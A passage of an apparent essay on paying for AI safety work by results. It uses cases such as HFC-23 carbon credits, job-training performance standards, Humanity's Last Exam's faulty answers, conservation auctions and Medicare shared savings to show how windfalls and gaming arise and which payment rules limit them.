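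Burning the gas was cheap. A typical factory in the scheme produced about 30 grams of HFC-23 with each kilogram of refrigerant, which gave these figures in the scheme's early years:

| For each kilogram of refrigerant | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value of 0.351 credits at €10 each | €3.51 |
| Cost of destroying the HFC-23 | €0.09 |
| Wholesale price of the refrigerant | €1.60 |

A factory could therefore earn more than twice as much from destroying its waste as from selling its product. The 19 factories that joined expected to earn about 82 million credits a year, worth more than €800 million at €10 each. Destroying all the HFC-23 from developing countries would have cost about $31 million a year. Credit prices later peaked above €24, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* (2016).

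Most of this windfall was rent at first, since the factories would probably have released the gas if nobody had paid them. But it also took up much of the scheme. In Marketplace's *Greenhouse gas cuts hurt by loophole leak* (2007), the researcher Michael Wara complained that money for cutting emissions in developing countries was going into this one industry. By January 2008, HFC-23 projects had received 55% of all credits issued. Renewable energy made up 60% of the projects in the pipeline, but those projects were smaller and less able to bear the fixed costs of registration.

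The scheme's board saw that companies might build factories just to earn credits for burning the waste. It admitted only factories with at least three years of production records from 2000 to 2004, and used those records to cap each factory's credits. It also gave no credit for waste above 3% of refrigerant output. But companies learned about the scheme in 2003, while they could still influence the records.

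Those records looked suspicious. Output at the participating factories grew by 50% between 2002 and 2004, when analysts had predicted 33%. The factories reported average waste of 2.99%, almost exactly the 3% limit, although the chemical company DuPont had cut waste to 1.3% at its American plant. Neither figure proves manipulation, because demand for refrigerant was growing, the board had chosen 3% as a rough average for developing countries, and waste rates at the first ten factories varied quite widely around the average.

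*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) provides better evidence by comparing periods when factories could and could not claim credits. The factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when it earned them no credits. At two factories, monthly refrigerant output fell below a quarter of its average after they reached their credit limit.

Russian factories took part in a separate scheme for industrialised countries, called Joint Implementation. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, describe two projects that at first used the UN scheme's safeguards against making extra waste. In June 2011 the projects switched to a payment rule without those safeguards and applied it back to the start of 2010. Waste gas rose abruptly in the second quarter of 2011, to levels the plants had never reached, and stayed high. The increase came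 mostly from producing more waste per tonne of product, rather than from making more product.

Schneider and Kollmuss estimated that four Russian plants received 28 to 33 million excess credits for HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride. That was 66–79% of the credits they earned in periods without safeguards. In The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*, Kollmuss said that researchers could not prove fraud and could only point to the timing.

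The projects' paperwork also contained warning signs. The original documents stated that both plants had burned some of their HFC-23 before the projects began. In 2011 the projects called this inaccurate and claimed the plants had burned none, which raised the baseline. Different auditing firms confirmed the two versions. Two projects also claimed to prevent 93 to 199 tonnes of sulphur hexafluoride emissions a year, but Russia's national inventory had recorded at most 53 tonnes in any year from 2000 to 2007.

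### How much harm did the extra gas do?

Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) argue in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* that critics of the UN scheme counted only the errors in the factories' favour. The scheme kept each factory's baseline constant while refrigerant production in developing countries was growing. A factory that would have expanded without the scheme therefore received no credit for some of the gas it destroyed.

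A study of 12 factories in China and Mexico between 2006 and 2013 compared the two kinds of error. In its middle scenario, the factories received credits for about 5,930 tonnes of HFC-23 that they would never have released and no credits for about 5,940 tonnes that they would have released, so the errors almost exactly cancelled out. If emissions without the scheme would have been low, the factories were credited for about 8,000 tonnes too many. If emissions would have been high, they were credited for about 34,000 tonnes too few.

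The result depends on growth that nobody could observe, and the middle scenario comes from one expert's view of how fast a single factory might have expanded. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that the UN scheme greatly increased emissions overall. It doesn't apply to the Russian plants, where the safeguards were no longer in place. Even if the result is right, factories still earned a rent, because they received about €10 for work that cost less than €1.

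High rent also gave governments a reason not to regulate. If China had required its factories to burn HFC-23, they would have had to do so even without the credits, and could have lost them. China instead taxed the credit revenue at 65%, which raised more than $2 billion. An AI developer that earns $400,000 for each repair would have a similar reason to oppose a law requiring the repairs.

### Children who might have needed special education

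A windfall can also come from a bad prediction, without anyone changing their behaviour. In 2013, Goldman Sachs and the investor J. B. Pritzker agreed to lend up to $7 million for preschool places in Utah through a social impact bond. Under this kind of contract, investors pay for a public service and get their money back if it achieves a stated result.

The result was that fewer children needed special education. Children took a picture vocabulary test before preschool, and the contract treated those who scored very low as likely to need special education later. The state saved about $2,600 for each year one of these children went without special education. Investors received 95% of the savings until they had recovered their loan with interest, and a smaller share after that.

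The test flagged 110 children in the first group to reach kindergarten. Only one of them used special education that year, and the investors received about $267,000. Early-education researchers told the New York Times in 2015 that this was hard to believe. Even well-funded preschools had cut special education use by at most half, and more typically by 10–20%. They suspected the test had flagged many children who would have managed without help. It measured English vocabulary, so a child who spoke another language at home could get a low score without having a learning problem.

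Suppose only 11 of the 110 children would have needed special education without preschool. The programme then helped 10 of them avoid it, and the public paid about $26,700 for each of those 10, compared with the roughly $2,450 per child that the contract appeared to pay.

The programme's supporters pointed out that the school district had tracked earlier preschool pupils with low scores, and few of them had needed special education either. This fits the critics' theory just as well as the theory that preschool works. Only a comparison with low scorers who had missed preschool could tell the two theories apart, and the payment formula did not include one. The preschool may well have helped the children in other ways that the contract did not count.

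A contract for preventing AI incidents could go wrong in the same way. If a scanner labels 110 behaviours as likely to cause harm and only one causes harm after the contractor's work, the payer still needs to know how many would have caused harm without that work.

### Trainees who were easy to place

The US Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) let contractors choose their own cases. From 1982, more than 600 local centres offered poor people training and help finding jobs. States rewarded centres whose trainees met targets for employment and wages, measured either when the trainees left the programme or 13 weeks later. A successful centre could receive an extra 20–30% of its budget.

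The targets were based on how many trainees had jobs, including those who would have found jobs anyway. Suppose one applicant has an 80% chance of a job without training and 85% with it, while another has a 20% chance without training and 45% with it. Training adds five times as much to the second applicant's chances, but a centre that wants the reward will take the first.

This is cream-skimming, and critics of the programme expected it to do great damage. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002) point out in *The Performance of Performance Standards* that this happens only if the easy cases gain less from training than the hard ones. If people who would do well anyway also benefit most, cream-skimming makes the programme more efficient.

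To find out, Heckman and colleagues used a randomised experiment at 16 centres, in which some accepted applicants were offered training and others were kept out of the programme for 18 months. Nobody can observe the same person's earnings both with and without training, so they assumed that training did not change people's order in the earnings ranking. They could then compare the person at each point in one group's ranking with the person at the same point in the other's.

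Women in the lowest fifth earned nothing over the 18 months with or without the programme, so they gained nothing. The gain was positive and roughly constant from there up to the top tenth, where it was larger. A centre that chose a woman from the 70th percentile over one from the 40th therefore gave up very little gain. The gain for men was also roughly constant between the 10th and 50th percentiles.

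Heckman and colleagues then checked whether gains differed between groups that a caseworker could recognise, such as people with more schooling or more recent work. They found four statistically significant differences in 16 comparisons among women, and only one among men. They concluded that cream-skimming caused little gain or loss in efficiency. However, some estimates differed a lot between groups, and the samples were too small to rule out substantial losses. The law also required centres to serve people most in need, and cream-skimming could leave those people out even when it was efficient.

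Koning and Heinrich (2013) reported similar findings for job-placement providers whose contracts moved from partial to full payment by results. The providers cream-skimmed and gamed the rules in other ways, but this had little effect on the programmes' outcomes. Full payment by results seemed to get more readily employable people into jobs, but didn't make those jobs last longer.

These studies show that a payer shouldn't assume cream-skimming is costly. It is costly in the ten-failure example because somebody would fix 80% of the easy failures anyway, but only 5% of the hard ones. If somebody would fix only 5% of either kind anyway, the payer should want contractors to choose the easy failures, since a $50,000 repair would add almost as much as one that costs $1.0 million on average.

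The JTPA measure had a more serious fault than the selection it encouraged. Heckman and colleagues found that short-term employment and wages were only weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to the programme's long-term effect. One possible reason is that a good course may persuade somebody to continue studying. That person has no job 13 weeks later and counts as a failure, but may earn much more after five years. Similarly, a safety team that investigates why a model is deceptive could look worse for a year than one that patches each example of deception.

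### Reporting failures at the right time

Centres could also influence their scores by choosing when trainees officially left, ending some people's enrolment this year and carrying others over to the next.

Suppose a training centre receives an award if 60% of its leavers have jobs. Of the 100 trainees who have finished their courses, 56 have found work. If the centre reports all 100, it misses the target. If it keeps ten of the jobless trainees enrolled until next year, it reports 56 successes out of 90, or 62%, and receives the award. A centre that has no hope of reaching 60% does better to report every failure now, so that none of them count against next year's rate.

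In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke investigated whether centres were only rearranging their accounts or were also diverting staff time and other resources from useful work. They found that strategic reporting harmed the programme's true goal. The government repeatedly revised its measures after local managers learned to game them, and the managers then learned to game the new ones.

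Managers did not need to be selfish to choose easy cases. States added the award to a centre's budget, and the centre could not use it for staff bonuses. Heckman and colleagues show that even a centre that cares only about helping its trainees may choose easy cases this year if the award will let it help more people next year. If few centres win, and the award adds little to what the winners achieve, total output can fall because the other centres have distorted their work without winning an award. A charity that depends on safety contracts for next year's salaries is in much the same position.

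### Exam questions that models failed

A payment for finding a model's weaknesses can attract false findings. In September 2024, the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI offered a total of $500,000 for exam questions that leading AI models could not answer. They promised $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the resulting paper for contributors. The final exam, called Humanity's Last Exam, has 2,500 questions.

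The organisers tested each submitted question on several models, and human reviewers looked only at questions the models had failed. This was a sensible way to exclude easy questions, but it let through faulty questions along with difficult ones, because a model was also marked wrong when its answer was right and the contributor's was wrong.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have the wrong answer attached, and a question passes the test only if the models fail it. If the models correctly answer 90% of the good questions, they fail the other 95 and, in general, all 50 faulty ones. The faulty share rises from 5% of submissions to 34% of the questions that pass. If the models improve and answer 95% of the good questions, more than half of the questions that pass are faulty. Reviewers then have to remove a far larger share of the questions than the error rate in the original submissions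 would suggest.

In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse audited the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the official answers. It blamed much of this on the review process, which did not require reviewers to verify an answer fully if this would take more than five minutes.

The organisers had run a bounty for reporting faulty questions before they settled on the final 2,500. After the audit, they had experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and reported that the experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. They put the figure for the whole exam at about 15%. Some disagreement is normal on questions near the limits of what experts know, so an answer that one specialist disputes may still be right. But even by the organisers' estimate, a model with perfect knowledge might score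 only about 85%.

For a while, the exam therefore made models look further behind human experts than they were. Nobody has shown that contributors submitted wrong answers on purpose. But an honest mistake in the answer also makes a question very hard to answer "correctly", and making such a mistake is much easier than writing a good research-level question.

### Signs of distortion

A payer can look for these problems in a safety contract without proving what anybody intended.

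| Mechanism | Example in AI safety | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | Contractors repair only the failures that customers complain about | Some failures attract no attempts, while similar untreated models also improve on the paid ones |
| Manufacturing cases | A developer lets a fault spread because each repair earns money | The fault becomes more common when payment begins and rarer when the contractor reaches a payment limit |
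| Timing | A contractor delays reporting failed repairs until after the bonus date | Successes cluster just before the date and failures just after it |
| Relabelling | A tester classes harmless behaviour as dangerous, and the contractor then "prevents" the harm | The success rate is far above that of earlier work, and untreated cases also turn out well |
| An overstated record | A mistake in the answer key counts as a newly discovered weakness | An independent check of a random sample finds fewer real results |

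Most of these signs can have innocent causes. Successes may cluster before a deadline because people work harder when it is close. The payer can check whether the team also reports failures late, which extra effort would not explain. A sudden increase in a fault might come from a new model rather than the contract, so the payer should check whether the fault also became more common in models that no contract covers.

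A small random check can find a serious problem. If 18% of the results in a long list are wrong, a sample of ten will include at least one wrong result 86% of the time, and a sample of 30 more than 99% of the time. It takes a much larger sample to tell whether the true error rate is 18% or 29%.

The JTPA reduced cream-skimming between groups by adjusting each centre's target for the kinds of people it enrolled, but this left room for cream-skimming within each group, where it is less visible. Courty, Kim and Marschke, in *Curbing Creamskimming*, found that caseworkers enrolled more people from a group when the adjustment made that group more attractive. The extra recruits performed worse than that group's usual trainees, which suggests that caseworkers had been taking the strongest first. A payer who offers more for "deception" failures should check whether contractors repair only the simplest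 kinds of deception.

### When the product is nearly finished

A payment to someone who has already done most of the work may still buy something useful, even if it looks like a windfall, when the payer wants more than the invention itself. The best-known case is the vaccine commitment that donors made to poor countries. Stan writes in *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* that donors pledged $1.5 billion in 2007 and that Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline had developed qualifying vaccines by 2011.

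The companies sold their vaccines to poor countries for up to $3.50 a dose and received a subsidy of about the same amount on the first doses. A company's share of the $1.5 billion depended on what fraction of the annual target of 200 million doses it promised to supply. Each company initially promised 30 million doses a year for ten years, or 15% of the target, which entitled it to up to $225 million.

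Critics, including the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, objected that the money enriched two large companies whose vaccines were nearly finished. Both companies had been developing them for rich countries, where they could expect high prices. The dates support the critics, since four years is much too short to develop such a vaccine from scratch. If the donors wanted to pay for an invention, most of the subsidy was a windfall.

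The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, who helped develop the idea of such commitments, reply that the aim should depend on how close the product is to being ready. For a distant product, the payment has to make research worthwhile. For a near one, it has to persuade companies to build enough capacity to supply poor countries as well as rich ones. Companies may hesitate because, once they have paid for a factory, buyers can bargain the price down to little more than the cost of running it. A price promised for many years removes some of that risk.

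On this view, the payer should count additional doses. Kremer, Levin and Snyder compared the pneumococcal vaccine, which had an advance market commitment, with the rotavirus vaccine, which did not. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the rest of the world about five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. Stan also gives five years, and an estimate of 700,000 lives saved.

The comparison supports the claim that the programme got vaccines to children sooner, which counters the charge that it bought nothing. However, two vaccines can differ in many other ways, such as production problems and the order in which countries chose to introduce them. The comparison also leaves open how much of the money was rent. A subsidy of $150 million per company might have paid for the same factories, and only the companies knew whether it would.

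Suppose an AI developer has already built a reliable way to detect sabotage by its own models. A prize for inventing such a detector would buy nothing new. A payment for adapting it to other companies' models and supporting them for five years might buy a lot, because the developer has little reason to do that work for its competitors.

### The defence of early windfalls

Early windfalls may also bring in new people. The reader who defended the AI Alignment Prize's awards for work that established researchers would have done anyway agreed that such payments waste money on their own. But the reader thought they changed other people's expectations. If a few researchers produce most of the best work, they will win the first rounds. Others will spend months learning the field only after they see that the payments continue.

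Important new alignment work could easily take more than a year. The reader thought that anyone who expects prizes to produce it within six months is assuming that alignment is fairly easy and that many people can already do the work. A payer who accepts this argument should promise at the start to keep offering prizes for some time, because few people will plan six months of work around a prize that may disappear.

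The AI Alignment Prize gives this defence little support. The number of entries fell in every round after the first, although it should have risen if the defence were right. But entrants had no promise that the prize would continue, and the sums were small, so the prize was a poor test of what a large and reliable programme could do.

A payer could get better evidence by comparing similar research topics, promising three years of prizes for some chosen at random and a single prize for the others. If the defence is right, the topics with the longer promise should attract more first-time entrants in the second and third years, and these people should have started their projects after seeing the earlier awards. The payer would also have to ask what they would otherwise have been doing, because a programme that only moves safety researchers from one topic to another has not expanded the field.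 If the same people keep winning and the number of entries doesn't grow, the early payments were probably just windfalls.

The newcomers also have to produce enough additional fixes to cover the cost of the early windfall. In the ten-failure example, the payer spends $1.92 million on fixes that would have happened anyway. If it later offers $1.0 million for each hard fix and values each one at $1.3 million, as in the section on dividing credit, it gains $300,000 per additional fix. The windfall would therefore have to lead to more than six additional hard fixes for the payer to break even. At a 30% success rate, that means about 21 attempts that nobody would have made otherwise. Smaller early prizes would need to attract fewer newcomers, but they might also persuade fewer people to enter the field.

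## Payment rules that limit windfalls

A payer can change the payment rule to avoid spending $1.92 million on fixes that would have happened anyway. The table below applies four rules to the ten failures, assuming perfect testing and no risk premium. At a flat $400,000, contractors fix the six easy failures and don't attempt the four hard ones. Under the other three rules they attempt all ten, which raises the chance of a fix for each hard failure from 5% to 30%. This produces one more hard fix on average, in addition to the 1.2 extra easy fixes.

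| Rule | Easy fix | Hard fix | Expected spending | Rent | Additional fixes | Cost per additional fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $2.4M | $2.1M | 1.2 | $2.0M |
| Flat $1.0M | $1.0M | $1.0M | $7.2M | $5.7M | 2.2 | $3.27M |
| $1.053M × chance that nobody would have fixed it anyway | $211,000 | $1.0M | $2.46M | $0.96M | 2.2 | $1.12M |
| Break-even price | $50,000 | $1.0M | $1.5M | $0 | 2.2 | $0.68M |

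The flat $1.0 million payment is just enough to get contractors to take on the hard cases, but they also collect it for the six easy ones. It costs the payer $4.8 million more than the flat $400,000 payment and raises the number of additional fixes by one.

Under the discounted rule, the payer multiplies $1.053 million by the chance that nobody would have made the fix without the payment. That chance is 95% for a hard failure, which gives a price of $1.0 million, and 20% for an easy one, which gives about $211,000. The payer no longer pays full price for fixes it would probably have gotten for free. But an easy fix costs the contractor only $50,000, so contractors still make a profit of about $161,000 on each.

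Break-even prices remove that rent too, but the payer can set them only if it knows what each fix costs. It can't infer the cost from how likely the fix was to happen anyway, because some cheap fixes would never have happened without a payment and some expensive ones are already under way.

Ferraro (2005) describes three ways for conservation buyers to handle the same problem of not knowing landowners' costs. They can look for visible traits that go with low costs, offer a menu of contracts, or hold an auction. A funder of safety work can use all three, along with several rules that require less information.

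### Tiers set by outside experts

Outside experts, like the board that Rehse, Valet and Walter propose, can sort the failures into an easy tier at $50,000 and a hard tier at $1 million. The experts need time to study each failure and should have no stake in the contracts.

If the experts put one easy failure in the hard tier, the payer spends an extra $950,000, which raises total spending from $1.5 million to $2.45 million. The discounted rule costs almost exactly the same, so misclassifying one failure in ten cancels the advantage of knowing costs. If the experts put a hard failure in the easy tier, the payer loses no money, but nobody attempts it.

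A contractor would also gain $950,000 by persuading the experts to move an easy failure to the higher tier. Adding tiers makes each move less valuable but gives more contractors grounds to argue for a higher one. With ten evenly spaced tiers between the same two prices, moving up one tier is worth about $106,000, and nearly every failure is close to a boundary. Two or three tiers are probably enough unless the experts can measure difficulty precisely. The payer should set the tiers before contractors say which failures they want to work on.

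### Competitive bids

In a second-price auction, the lowest bidder gets the contract and the payer pays the second-lowest bid. If three teams could make an easy fix for $50,000, $70,000 and $90,000, the cheapest team wins and receives $70,000. Its rent is $20,000, compared with $350,000 at the flat price. A team that bids above its cost cannot raise its payment and may lose the contract, so it does best to bid its actual cost.

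The auction needs at least two capable teams that don't coordinate their bids. For a hard failure, teams would bid a price per success, and the lowest bid may come from the team that most overestimates its chances. A team that wrongly expects to succeed 60% of the time could bid $500,000, win, and keep a better team from trying. The payer can limit this by reopening the contract if the winner has not succeeded by a set date.

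A payer who also cares about quality can score each bid on price and quality together. *Scoring and Favoritism in Optimal Procurement Design* (2024) explains that honest bidding is also firms' best strategy in one version of this, the second-score auction, unless they have investment costs. Safety teams that must build tools before they can compete may therefore bid strategically.

Competition also does nothing to favor work that would not happen without the payment. A developer that has already scheduled a repair can bid close to zero for it and will beat every team that needs the money to do the work.

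### What happened in the Conservation Reserve auctions

American farmland provides the best test of this problem. The US Department of Agriculture's Conservation Reserve Program pays landowners $1.6–1.8 billion a year to stop growing crops on environmentally sensitive land for ten years. Each landowner asks for a yearly rent per acre and chooses what to do with the land instead, such as plant grass or trees. The department scores the offers and accepts all those above a cut-off. To keep out land that nobody would have farmed anyway, it requires new applicants to have grown crops on the land in at least four years of an earlier period.

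Aspelund and Russo (2024), in *Additionality and Asymmetric Information in Environmental Markets*, matched bids from seven auctions between 2009 and 2021 with satellite data on land use. Landowners could not predict the exact cut-off, so those who narrowly won resembled those who narrowly lost. After the auctions, the narrow winners grew crops on about 8 percentage points less of their land than the narrow losers. The gap would have been about four times as large if all the winners had been additional, meaning that they would have farmed the contracted land without the contract. Estimates of the share of these marginal winners who were additional ranged from 21% to 31%, depending on the data and method, and averaged 26%.

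Aspelund and Russo also checked whether winners were breaking the rules or moving their crops to other fields. They found no sign of either, so the small effect was due to landowners who would have left the land alone without a contract.

Rejected bidders provided further evidence because they showed what landowners do without a payment. Among the 82% of bidders rejected in the 2016 auction, those who had asked for less rent were less likely to farm the land afterwards. An auction that favours low bids therefore tends to select people who would have left their land unfarmed anyway. Payments were especially unlikely to change the behaviour of bidders who chose tree contracts.

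Using a model of bidding, Aspelund and Russo estimated that each auction produced $126 million of net social benefit. That was 15% of what an ideal allocation could achieve, although no real auction may be able to reach that ideal. They then simulated scores that took account of how likely each landowner was to farm without a contract:

| Change to the auction | Added benefit per auction |
|---|---|
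| Score the types of contract by expected additionality | $128M |
| Score the land by expected additionality as well | $46M |
| Award fewer contracts | $110M |
| Total | $284M |

These changes close 41% of the gap to the ideal, while a better auction format that still treated every landowner as additional did slightly worse than the existing auction. The dollar figures depend on the model and on estimates of what conservation is worth, so they are less certain than the finding about marginal winners. Even under the best scores, the government paid more than the environmental benefits were worth, because the other winners were less likely to be additional than the marginal ones.

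A funder of safety work can score bids the same way. Suppose a fix is worth $1.3 million, and a developer asks $100,000 for a repair it has a 90% chance of making even without the payment. Paying the developer adds $130,000 in expected value, and subtracting the price leaves a score of $30,000. If an outside team asks $500,000 for a repair that has only a 10% chance of happening without the payment, paying it adds $1.17 million in expected value, for a score of $670,000. The outside team has the higher score, but an auction on price alone would choose the developer.

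The scores should use facts that bidders can't easily change. Aspelund and Russo used soil productivity but left out recent land use, because landowners might change it to improve their scores. For AI, the number of customer complaints before the payer announced the contract is safer to use than a developer's account of its own plans. The payer should also track the failures for which it rejected every bid. If developers fix half of them within a year, the payer should apply a large discount to similar failures in the next round.

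### A bounty that rises

A payer who doesn't know the right price can start with a low offer, say $50,000, and raise it by $50,000 a month until a team accepts. That team gets an exclusive right to attempt the fix for a limited time. Without that right, teams could finish the work secretly and wait for a better price before submitting it.

The drawback is delay, since the price takes 19 months to reach the $1.0 million that a hard failure requires. Faster increases shorten the wait but give contractors more rent, because the price rises further above their costs.

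A team's rent depends on how likely a rival is to take the job first. Suppose a team can make an easy fix for $50,000. It would earn $200,000 by accepting a bounty of $250,000. If it waits a month, the bounty rises to $300,000 and it could earn $250,000, but with a 20% chance of losing the job to a rival, it would still earn only $200,000 on average. The team therefore accepts at about $250,000. If the chance is only 5% a month, it waits until the bounty reaches $1 million. A rising bounty works badly for a failure that only one team can fix, unless the payer sets a low ceiling.

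### Menus of contracts

Contractors can sort themselves if the payer offers contracts that suit different costs. This is the idea behind Laffont and Tirole's 1986 model.

In a simplified example, each attempt costs the contractor $50,000 if the failure is easy and $300,000 if it is hard. Both figures include $20,000 of careful planning that is never invoiced, so the billed costs are $30,000 and $280,000. Without the planning, the billed costs would rise by $50,000, to $80,000 and $330,000. The payer knows these figures but not which failures are easy.

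| Offer | Paid per easy attempt | Paid per hard attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 for any attempt | $300,000 | $300,000 | $3.0M |
| Choice of $50,000 fixed, or all billed costs | $50,000 | $330,000 | $1.62M |
| Choice of $150,000 fixed, or $132,000 plus 60% of billed costs | $150,000 | $300,000 | $2.1M |

When full reimbursement is an option, a contractor with an easy failure gains nothing by claiming that the failure is hard, because it gets back only what it spends. It will therefore choose the fixed price if that price is even a few dollars above $50,000. A contractor with a hard failure chooses reimbursement and has no reason to plan carefully, which wastes $30,000 per attempt.

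If contractors bear 40% of billed costs, planning saves them $20,000, which just covers the effort of planning. The payer then saves $30,000 on each hard attempt. But a contractor with an easy failure could now take the $132,000 fee, bill very little and earn $100,000. To keep that contractor on the fixed price, the payer has to raise it to $150,000. Sharing costs is therefore worthwhile only if fewer than about 23% of the failures are easy. Here 60% are, so the payer is better off accepting some waste on the hard ones.

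A contractor who chooses reimbursement is paid even if the attempt fails, so the menu is in effect a choice between an outcome payment and a grant. The reimbursement option has the weaknesses of a grant, so the payer needs reliable accounts and some way to screen the teams.

### Assigning the cases

Contractors can't choose only the easy failures if the payer assigns the work. The payer could offer one contractor all ten failures at a single price per fix. Attempting all ten costs $1.5 million and produces 7.2 fixes on average, so the contractor breaks even at about $208,000 per fix. On average, the payer spends the same as it would with a separate break-even price for each failure, but it needs to know only the average cost and success rate for the whole list.

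A contractor who accepts the list can still do the easy fixes and pretend to work on the rest. Six easy fixes would bring in $1.25 million for $300,000 of work. A failed attempt at a hard fix may look much like no attempt, so the payer has to inspect the contractor's records. If the payer withholds the whole payment when it discovers a skipped attempt, it must inspect at least 76% of the time to make skipping unprofitable.

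Fallah and Jordan found that a payer with a limited number of inspectors may stop checking contractors who are expensive to inspect. Contractors could exploit this by keeping their work hard to inspect. The contract should therefore specify which records contractors must keep and give inspectors access to those records.

Small teams could not take on ten failures, but the payer could assign each team two at random. A team would have to agree before the draw, or it would refuse the hard ones. It would have a 13% chance of drawing two hard failures, and would then expect to lose $475,000 if paid $208,000 per fix. Few small teams could accept that risk without a large premium. Random assignment also wastes expertise when teams specialise in particular kinds of failure.

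### Pay relative to peers

If better training data makes every model safer, a payer can remove the shared improvement by comparing contractors with one another. Suppose three teams working on similar models reduce their failure rates by 8, 9 and 13 percentage points, and better data accounts for 6 points of each reduction. At $100,000 a point, the payer would owe $3.0 million without an adjustment, although the teams' own work accounts for only $1.2 million of that.

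If the payer instead pays each team for the amount by which it beats the average of the other two, the best team receives $450,000 and the others get nothing, even though they improved their models by 2 and 3 points beyond the common gain. The payer can correct for this by adding a fixed sum for every team, but it then has to work out how much improvement a typical team adds.

Relative pay also gives teams a reason to keep useful methods from each other, since one team's success lowers another's payment. The payer can avoid this by using models that no contractor is working on as the comparison, if it can find suitable ones. Relative pay makes most sense when outside events strongly affect all the teams and they have little to learn from each other.

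### Caps and thresholds

A cap limits how much a mistake can cost, but a single cap on the whole contract may raise the price of each additional fix, meaning one that would not have happened without the payment. If the payer offers $1.0 million per fix and stops at $3 million, contractors will use up the budget by rushing to fix three easy failures. On average, only 0.6 of those three fixes would be additional, at $5 million per additional fix. Separate caps for easy-looking and hard-looking failures would keep some money for the hard ones. A contractor who reaches any cap has no further reason to work.

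A threshold reduces payments for luck. In the earlier example, with 400 test prompts before and after the work, a team that changed nothing would receive about $85,000 on average. If the payer pays nothing for a measured improvement below 3.5 points and the full amount above it, that team has a 5% chance of being paid, and its average payment falls to about $22,000. But a team that really lowers the failure rate from 10% to 7% would go unpaid about 60% of the time.

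Public health insurers use both limits. *Incorporating shared savings programs into primary care* describes schemes that share savings with doctors only above a minimum and cap the payment at a percentage of expected spending. It adds that random variation weakens the incentive to save, because doctors who make real savings may be paid nothing.

### Medicare's minimum savings rate

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, has used such a threshold since 2012 in its Shared Savings Program. Groups of doctors and hospitals, called accountable care organisations, can earn a bonus if they meet quality standards and their patients' care costs less than a benchmark. Under the original rules, a group that took no risk of a penalty could keep up to half of the savings.

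To earn anything, these groups had to save at least 3.9% if they had 5,000 patients, 2.5% if they had 20,000 and 2% if they had 60,000. Medicare chose the thresholds so that a group with no real savings would have a 10% chance of a bonus at 5,000 patients, 5% at 20,000 and 1% at 50,000. DeLia, Hoover and Cantor (2012), in *Statistical Uncertainty in the Medicare Shared Savings Program*, calculated how often groups with real savings would go unpaid:

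| True savings | No bonus, 5,000 patients | No bonus, 20,000 patients | No bonus, 50,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 2% | 73% | 62% | 58% |
| 4% | 49% | 16% | 3% |
| 6% | 24% | 1% | Under 0.1% |

The thresholds protect Medicare much better than they protect small groups. A group with 5,000 patients that saves 4% has about an even chance of receiving nothing, even though it may have spent heavily to achieve the savings. Medicare later let some low-revenue groups that missed the minimum share savings at a reduced rate (CMS, *Medicare Shared Savings Program Shared Savings and Losses and Assignment Methodology Specifications*, 2024). It did so to help groups with less capital invest in better care, according to HFMA's *CY 2023 Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule Summary Part II* (2022).

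A threshold can't correct a bad baseline. Medicare at first set each group's benchmark from its own past spending, so wasteful groups had the most to gain. Srivastava, Shay and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable Care Organization Efficiency on Entry and Shared Savings Bonuses*, compared 402 groups by their first-year spending, adjusted for their patients' health. In the fourth year, 59.0% of the least efficient quarter of groups earned a bonus, compared with 31.6% of the most efficient quarter. The average bonus was $399 per patient for the least efficient and $226 for the most efficient.

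Some of these bonuses were not windfalls, since a wasteful group that cuts its spending saves Medicare money. The study also covered only groups that stayed in the program for at least four years. But an efficient group had less left to cut, and any savings it made lowered its later benchmarks (the ratchet effect). Modern Healthcare's *Why Medicare Shared Savings proposals matter for ACO growth* (2026) reports that Medicare has proposed changes to reduce this effect.

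In 2017, Medicare began to include average spending in a group's region in its benchmark, a form of pay relative to peers. Bonuses became more common among both efficient and inefficient groups, and Srivastava and colleagues found that the gap between them did not narrow significantly. More high-spending groups also left, according to the journalist Bailey's summary of *Benchmarking changes and selective participation in the Medicare shared savings program* (Lyu, Chernew and McWilliams, 2023). A group that already spent less than its region's average could now earn a bonus without improving. Brookings' *Understanding the latest ACO savings* warns that savings measured against the benchmarks have recently been overstated for this reason.

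*How Benchmark Changes Affect Participation in Accountable Care Organizations* (Chen and McWilliams, 2025) found that groups were 7 percentage points more likely to drop out if the 2017 change had in effect lowered their benchmark. A payer that removes too much rent from a voluntary contract may lose the contractors who have the most to improve.

Researchers disagree about whether the Medicare Shared Savings Program saved money overall. Ryan and Markovitz (2023), in *Estimated Savings From the Medicare Shared Savings Program*, estimated that Medicare lost between $775 million and $2.1 billion from 2013 to 2021. *Budgetary Impact of the Medicare Shared Savings Program on Traditional Medicare* instead puts savings from 2012 to 2023 at $20.1–29.2 billion, or $4.3–13.4 billion after bonuses of $15.8 billion. The two papers cover different periods and use different estimates of what patients would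 have cost without the programme. Even on the favourable estimate, bonuses equalled 54–79% of the savings.

### Expiry and repricing

A price can become a windfall after the payer sets it, especially if a new AI tool makes a difficult repair easy. To limit this, the payer can let every price expire after, say, three months, and then run the best public tool on the remaining failures. The payer would remove from the list any failures the tool fixes and renew the prices for the rest.

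Contractors will charge for the risk that their price disappears. If a hard attempt takes so long that the team has a 40% chance of losing the price before it finishes, the break-even price rises from $1.0 million to $1.67 million. The payer can avoid most of this increase by guaranteeing the old price for six months to any team that has already started. It should ask for evidence of spending, or teams will register for every failure to protect the price.

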